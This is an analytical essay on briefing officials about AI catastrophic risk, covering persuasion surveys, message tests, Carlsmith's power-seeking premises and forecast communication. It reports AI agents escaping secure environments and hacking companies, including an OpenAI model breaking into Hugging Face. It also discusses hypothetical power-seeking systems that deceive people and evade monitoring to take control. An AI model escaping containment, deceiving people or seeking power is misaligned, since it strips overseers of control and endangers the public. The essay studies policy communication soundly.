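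About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The paper's abstract gives medians of 50% before and 70% after, which makes the change look three times as large. Respondents chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. 61% of respondents didn't change their answer.

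The people who had heard least about the subject moved most.

| Had heard or read about the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We would expect this pattern if people with more knowledge hold firmer beliefs, and it fits the results of the nutrition trial. The groups started with similar estimates, so the difference isn't just due to newcomers having more room to rise. But there were only 15 newcomers, and just two of the ten experts changed their minds.

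The study had no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel they ought to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early, the true average change was smaller. Kestin and Soares take people's increased confidence as a sign that their beliefs really changed, but wanting to please the speaker would also raise answers about both belief and confidence.

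Counterarguments seemed to stop estimates from rising in the AI Impacts poll, but evidently didn't at Harvard. One plausible reason is that Soares could answer each objection. The audience, speaker and length also differed, so only an experiment that varied the replies alone could show whether they made the difference.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. That correlation could arise even if reading about safety changed nobody's mind, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. At Harvard, people who had heard a great deal about the arguments were no more worried before the talk than those who had heard little.

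### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics object that briefing anyone on extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risk, its immediate harms or its benefits.

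The headlines on existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. These effects are modest and were measured immediately after reading. People can also think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting one.

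Participants remained concerned about present harms after reading about existential risk. In every group, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the first experiment, headlines about existential risk slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms. The strongest sign of distraction came in the second, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, which was larger, found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance.

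So the fear that one warning drives out the other looks exaggerated, at least for ordinary readers. It is less clear whether the result applies to officials. A survey participant can rate every risk at nine out of ten, but a committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. The ratings don't measure how governments spend their time and money, which is largely what concerns the critics.

### Catastrophic and concrete messages

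Other researchers have asked which messages about AI people find most motivating. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages on six themes. Each participant completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk ranked lowest.

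Existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups, although the abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics". Each theme had only three messages, so one badly worded message could lower its score. This happened with mental health, where a single line about an AI therapist caused most of the drop.

More importantly, the method only ranks messages against each other. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, and the highest-ranked might persuade hardly anyone, because the researchers didn't measure beliefs before and after or check whether anyone signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. The test is useful to a campaign choosing a slogan, but less useful to someone briefing an official on loss of control, because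 even a compelling brief about jobs wouldn't address that problem.

Citing a real incident may make the catastrophic message more concrete. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal Americans turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, Engagious replaced the three men with the story of an OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, and reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

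Engagious doesn't report how many people took part, and it didn't randomly assign them to scripts. It also made other changes between rounds, such as admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The August groups may have been more worried anyway after another month of news about AI. Still, it makes sense that a real event would do more than a prediction to convince someone who suspects scaremongering, and this is easy to test properly.

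Participants in the July groups supported the six proposed regulations, including safety tests and a way to switch systems off in an emergency, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If officials are similar, a brief that asks for one of these measures may not need to persuade them that AI poses an extinction risk.

Appeals to authority did badly in both the Engagious groups and the AI Impacts poll, yet ControlAI built its pitch around them. García Martínez advises against simply asserting that AI could cause extinction, because an adviser at a campaign group lacks the standing to make that claim. She recommends starting with what Nobel Prize winners and company heads have said. This may work better on politicians, who have to defend their positions in public and can cite a famous name when mocked. Or her briefings may have succeeded for other reasons, such as 45 minutes of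 conversation and a clear request at the end, and might have done as well or better with a different opening.

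## What is lost and kept when an AI risk argument is cut to one page

The instructor who taught Brazilian mayors about taxpayer letters could state a main result in one sentence, that simple reminders raised compliance by 10% in Peru. An official who remembers only that sentence still knows what the policy does and roughly how well it works. The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is much harder to shorten because it consists of several claims that must all be true, informed people disagree about how likely those claims are, and nobody can run a trial to measure the risk.

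### Six premises and one number

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, breaks the argument into six premises. It covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and that can make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimated how likely each premise was to hold by 2070 if the earlier ones did.

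| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress may be too slow |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of specialized tools may do the same jobs |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the problem |
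| 4. Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents may prompt people to act first |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People may regain control after the damage |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | The systems may create a good future anyway |

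Multiplying the six gives his estimate of the risk:

$$0.65\times0.80\times0.40\times0.65\times0.40\times0.95\approx0.05$$

A writer short of space may be tempted to cut the premises that raise the most doubts. If a brief leaves out Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, it argues that powerful AI is coming, that companies have strong reasons to build it, that some systems will seek power and do enormous damage, and that losing control of them would be a catastrophe. A reader who gives these four claims Carlsmith's probabilities gets 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.95, or 32%. That is more than six times his estimate, because leaving out a premise has the same effect as treating it as certain. Leaving out the second and sixth instead gives 6.8%, which is close to his estimate.

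Merging premises is safer than dropping them. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the argument to three premises: such systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). Their product is still about 5%. He lowered the second figure from 40% to 35% because the short version no longer assumes strong incentives to build the systems. Carlsmith warns, though, that using very few premises can hide how many separate things have to happen.

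Listing many premises can cause the opposite error, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are often reluctant to call anything almost certain. If six premises each deserve 99%, their combined probability should be about 94%, but a cautious reader who gives each one 90% ends up with about 53%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the six premises. Modest increases are enough to double the total, such as raising each of the first five figures by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. A one-page brief that quotes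 "5%" or "over 10%" will almost certainly leave all of this out.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, the speaker at the Harvard event, gave the three premises of the shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His figure is fairly close to Carlsmith's on the first premise, that someone will be able to build such systems, but nearly three times Carlsmith's on the second and nearly five times on the third. An official who saw only the two totals couldn't tell that Soares and Carlsmith disagree mainly about whether unsafe systems would succeed in taking power.

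An official can also assign their own probability to each premise. Most of the security practitioners in the IST survey expected human-level AI by 2035, so many of them would presumably put the first premise close to 100%. With Carlsmith's other figures unchanged, that raises the overall probability to about 8%.

### Three ways to shorten the argument

Most short documents about AI risk rely on named authorities, a concrete incident or a compact version of the reasoning, and many combine them.

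| Method | What the reader learns | What the reader can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Named authorities | Prominent people think the risk is serious | Why they think so, how likely they think it is, and who disagrees |
| One incident | Something has already gone wrong | Whether it could lead to a catastrophe |
| Chain of premises | What has to be true, and where the doubts are | The detailed evidence for each premise |

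*Congressional Briefing Printouts* (Torres, 2026) describes a four-page document to leave with US congressional offices, made with resources from ControlAI and PauseAI, another campaign group. The document covers who is "sounding the alarm" and includes a public statement on extinction risk, quotations from company heads, polling, examples of AI systems misbehaving and a policy proposal. Torres mentions objections and replies only when describing a separate one-page cheat sheet, which the visitor uses in the meeting and doesn't hand out. This is normal practice for a campaign, but staff who consult the document later may find only one side of the argument.

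Carlsmith and Soares could both sign a statement on extinction risk, despite their estimates of 5% and 77%. Authorities may also be less independent than they look. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with guidance from more than 100 experts. In July 2026, a United Nations scientific panel warned in a preliminary report that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The safety report makes a similar point, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". Yoshua Bengio chairs one project and co-chairs the other, so the two reports are not fully separate confirmations.

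An official who suspects AI companies' motives also has a reason to discount quotations from their heads, and a brief built around those quotations gives that official little else to consider. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that executives talk about extinction to distract officials from documented harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, praised voluntary rules moments later, and within months pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. This sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the later decisions, and Bengio, who is an academic, gives similar warnings.

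Citing an incident avoids this problem because the reader doesn't have to trust anyone's prediction. *AISN #79*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened in the OpenAI case and prevent a repeat. These events are relevant to the third and fourth premises because they suggest that developers can't fully control the systems they build, but they provide much less evidence about the fifth.

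An incident should change someone's estimate of a risk more if it would be surprising were the risk small. Suppose an official thinks such a break-in was 90% likely if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones, and 60% likely otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the incident should raise the probability of the third premise from 40% to 50%, and the total from 5.1% to 6.4% if the other figures stay the same. A vivid account of the break-in could easily move a reader much further.

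The same incident can also reassure officials. Carlsmith expected early failures to lead to recalls, new laws and changes in safety practice, and this was one of his main reasons for thinking the fourth premise might be false. An official who sees Congress respond to a break-in might conclude that this kind of correction is working. A brief that describes only the incident leaves readers to decide whether it is a reason for worry or reassurance.

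The International AI Safety Report's executive summary is closer to a digest of evidence than to an argument. Bengio and colleagues describe what is known about each risk and where evidence is missing, and they make no policy recommendations. Loss of control is one of eight risks they cover, along with cyberattacks, effects on jobs and others. They write that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. This is honest about the uncertainty, but it leaves readers to guess which outcome is most likely.

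Even a careful digest leaves out some risks. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that other assessments, including the UN panel's, cover the broader concerns. An official who reads only the summary may still see just the narrower list of risks, which is what worries Kayser-Bril.

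A chain of premises takes less space than one might expect. A version of Carlsmith's argument, with its main uncertainties and an objection, could read:

> Companies may build AI systems that plan and act better than people do, and they have strong commercial reasons to try. Nobody can yet guarantee that such systems won't seek power their makers never meant them to have. If some do, they could cause enormous damage, and people might fail to regain control. One researcher estimated the probability of each step and put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% in 2021, then above 10% in 2022. Another put it at 77%. These figures are personal judgements, because nobody can measure the risk directly. Other researchers expect human institutions to slow AI's effects and would prioritise stronger defences.

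That is just over 100 words, which leaves most of a page for a request and the evidence behind the most disputed step. Nobody has tested this wording on officials. The closest evidence is Nakajima's finding that a few sentences on method made an estimate's effect last longer, but those sentences described a school lottery, which is much easier to follow than a chain of conditional probabilities.

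### Giving officials an uncertain forecast

For decades, climate negotiators have had to use uncertain long-term forecasts. *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports a test of how 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference responded to such forecasts. More than half were active negotiators, and eight headed delegations.

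Each participant estimated the chance that global warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, between 2 and 3, between 3 and 4, or above 4. The researchers then showed them the major climate models' forecast for one path of future emissions and asked again. About 19% adopted the forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% didn't change any of their four estimates. On average, the new estimates were closer to participants' first guesses than to the forecast.

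Bosetti and colleagues consider this too cautious, since few negotiators can predict the climate better than the models. But the first question let participants allow for their own guesses about future emissions, while the second asked them to assume a given path. As the researchers acknowledge, participants who doubted that countries would follow that path may have kept relying on their own guesses. Negotiators also stayed further from the forecast than other policymakers did, perhaps because they didn't want to contradict their country's position.

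Even people who work with forecasts can find probabilities difficult. Only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the other participants' answers. An official who has to multiply six conditional probabilities to follow a brief faces a considerably harder task.

The researchers also varied how they showed the forecast. One group saw the average and the range covering 90% of the models' predictions, another also saw the outliers, and a third saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw all the dots were more likely to give estimates close to the forecast, except for warming above 4°C. They rated the three formats equally credible, so the dots probably helped by making the forecast clearer. Among 140 business students in the same exercise, the format made no significant difference. The student sample was smaller, so the different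 result may be due to chance, but it is a reason to test a brief on officials before relying on results from other groups.

The equivalent for AI would be to show individual researchers' estimates. This is clearly better than showing an average in one respect, because the average of Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% is 41%, which neither of them believes. But it could mislead officials, because each dot in the climate chart came from a model that calculated warming from physics, while each AI estimate is a personal judgement. If five researchers talk mostly to one another, their five dots may reflect one shared opinion. A wide spread might also persuade some officials that nobody knows anything and that they can ignore the subject.

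More recent experiments with policymakers, such as those by Vivalt and Coville, have mostly used estimates of a programme's effects rather than forecasts of events that may never happen. The 2026 International AI Safety Report added scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to help policymakers understand the range of possible outcomes, but nobody appears to have published a test of whether these additions help.

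### How far the earlier findings transfer

Most of the policies in the earlier trials were cheap, local and uncontroversial. A mayor who tries reminder letters can see within a year or two whether more people pay their taxes. But a legislator who votes to restrict the most powerful AI systems may never learn whether the vote prevented anything, and the affected companies will object. Most Spanish towns ignored free advice about Wikipedia even when it came from an ally, so officials will probably be even less likely to act on a request that brings opposition and has no visible benefit.

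A brief about AI may have an advantage over briefs on other subjects, because many local officials feel poorly informed about AI and a brief could give them their first opinion. A brief from an AI company would also have this advantage. If first opinions are easy to form, whoever reaches an official first benefits, whether or not they are right.

This advantage will shrink if officials start taking their views on AI from their party. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 US state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that AI regulation had broad support across parties, partly because legislators deferred to non-partisan experts and neither party was yet identified with the issue. They argue that this has been changing as lobbying becomes better coordinated and legislators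 move from mild measures to stricter ones.

The survey had a response rate of about 2% and took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence about the early agreement than about what followed. The case studies covered only bills that became law, which may have made AI policy look more cooperative than it was. Surveys of local officials by Hatz and colleagues point the opposite way, with the gap between Democrats and Republicans in support for regulating AI falling from 32 points in 2022 to 16 in 2023. Both findings could be right if officials agree that AI needs regulation but disagree about how to regulate it.

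Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which policy they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to. A brief involves all four. Describing AI risk as a matter of national security, consumer protection or civil rights could change which officials it attracts and which it puts off, even if the evidence is identical. Campaigners can look for the policy area where a proposal meets least resistance, a tactic Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping".

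If AI does become partisan, the Spanish results suggest choosing a sender who shares the reader's politics. But a well-known progressive group that campaigns on AI risk might persuade Democrats while leading Republicans to see the subject as a progressive cause. The Spanish trial couldn't have detected this effect, because it sent private emails about Wikipedia, which never became a political issue. For now, a non-partisan expert may be the better choice for a brief that goes to both parties, and separate partisan senders make more sense where the parties have already divided.

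### Persuading by authority or omission

A brief that persuades by quoting famous people or leaving out objections would work just as well if its conclusion were wrong. Suppose, hypothetically, that half the campaigns sending briefs are right, and that briefs like this persuade 30% of readers either way. Half of the people they persuade will then believe something false. If briefs that show their reasoning persuade 30% of readers when they are right and only 15% when they are wrong, that share falls to a third. Officials can't notice a weak step that the writer has removed, though the experiments with mayors and councillors in six democracies suggest that many would miss it even if it were left in.

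Officials can't check every claim themselves, so they have good reason to defer to experts who mostly agree and have nothing to gain. But experts disagree about AI risk, so a brief that quotes only the worried ones misrepresents expert opinion, even if every quotation is accurate.

A fair brief would have to include the position that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organizations will adapt much more slowly, which will limit how fast AI changes society. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued against treating AI as something like a separate species.

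Their policy advice also differs from that of most campaigns on AI risk. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely mainly on making models safe or keeping them from people who would misuse them. They would put much more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and have begun testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

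Kapoor and colleagues don't give probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, but their argument bears mainly on the fifth, that damage would grow into a permanent loss of human power. An official who found them convincing might halve the probability of that premise to 20%, which would reduce Carlsmith's original total to about 2.6%. Many people would still consider that far too high for a catastrophe on this scale. The larger practical difference may therefore be in which policies the official favors, since someone who expects institutions to contain the damage will want to strengthen them before trying to slow AI development.

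One reply, suggested by Carlsmith's argument, is that clinical trials delay a drug company because it obeys the law, but a power-seeking AI system could steal money, hack computers or deceive people to get round such obstacles. Carlsmith also accepts that real systems would face constraints, including monitoring, limited computing power and defences that use other AI systems. The question is whether the obstacles that slow ordinary uses of AI would also stop a system that was trying to evade them. A brief could include this question in one sentence, which would be more useful to an official than another quotation.

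Kapoor and Bommasani also helped write the International AI Safety Report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor. A campaign that cited the report's "100 experts" in support of a ban on superintelligence would be using these three people's names for a policy the report doesn't recommend.

Including their position may make a brief less persuasive, as counterarguments seemed to do in the AI Impacts poll. Answering objections in the brief still seems better than leaving them out, though nobody has yet tested this on officials. If officials lose their concern as soon as they see a reasonable objection, they will probably also lose it when a colleague or a lobbyist raises one, and they may then trust the campaign less for having left it out.
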